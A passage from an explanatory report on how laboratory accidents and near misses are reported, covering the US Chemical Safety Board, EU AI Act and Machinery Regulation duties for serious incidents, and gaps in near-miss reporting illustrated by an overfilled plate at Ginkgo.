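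The Chemical Safety Board, a separate federal agency, investigates accidental chemical releases that cause death, serious injury or substantial property damage. Its *FY 2025 Performance and Accountability Report* (2026) describes it as "nonregulatory", so the board can find and publish the cause of an accident but doesn't write safety rules for laboratories. Companies reported 120 incidents to it in fiscal 2025, according to the National Society of Professional Engineers. President Trump proposed closing the board, but Congress gave it $14 million for fiscal 2026, as King & Spalding's *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget* reports.

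In Europe, employers report workplace accidents under national rules. The AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which could include an injury that a model's plan helped to cause. The Commission's additions to the Machinery Regulation must also reflect the Act's rules on reporting serious incidents, so makers of some AI-controlled machines should have a similar duty by August 2028.

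Reports of near misses mostly stay inside the laboratory. OSHA's appendix advises workers to report them, but following it is voluntary, and it doesn't cover telling other laboratories. The Machinery Regulation requires the Commission to consider serious "close calls" when it decides which types of machine need stricter assessment, but national governments supply that information only every five years, which is too slow to warn anyone about a fault such as a loose temperature probe. The overfilled plate at Ginkgo injured nobody and released nothing dangerous, so none of these rules would have required a report.
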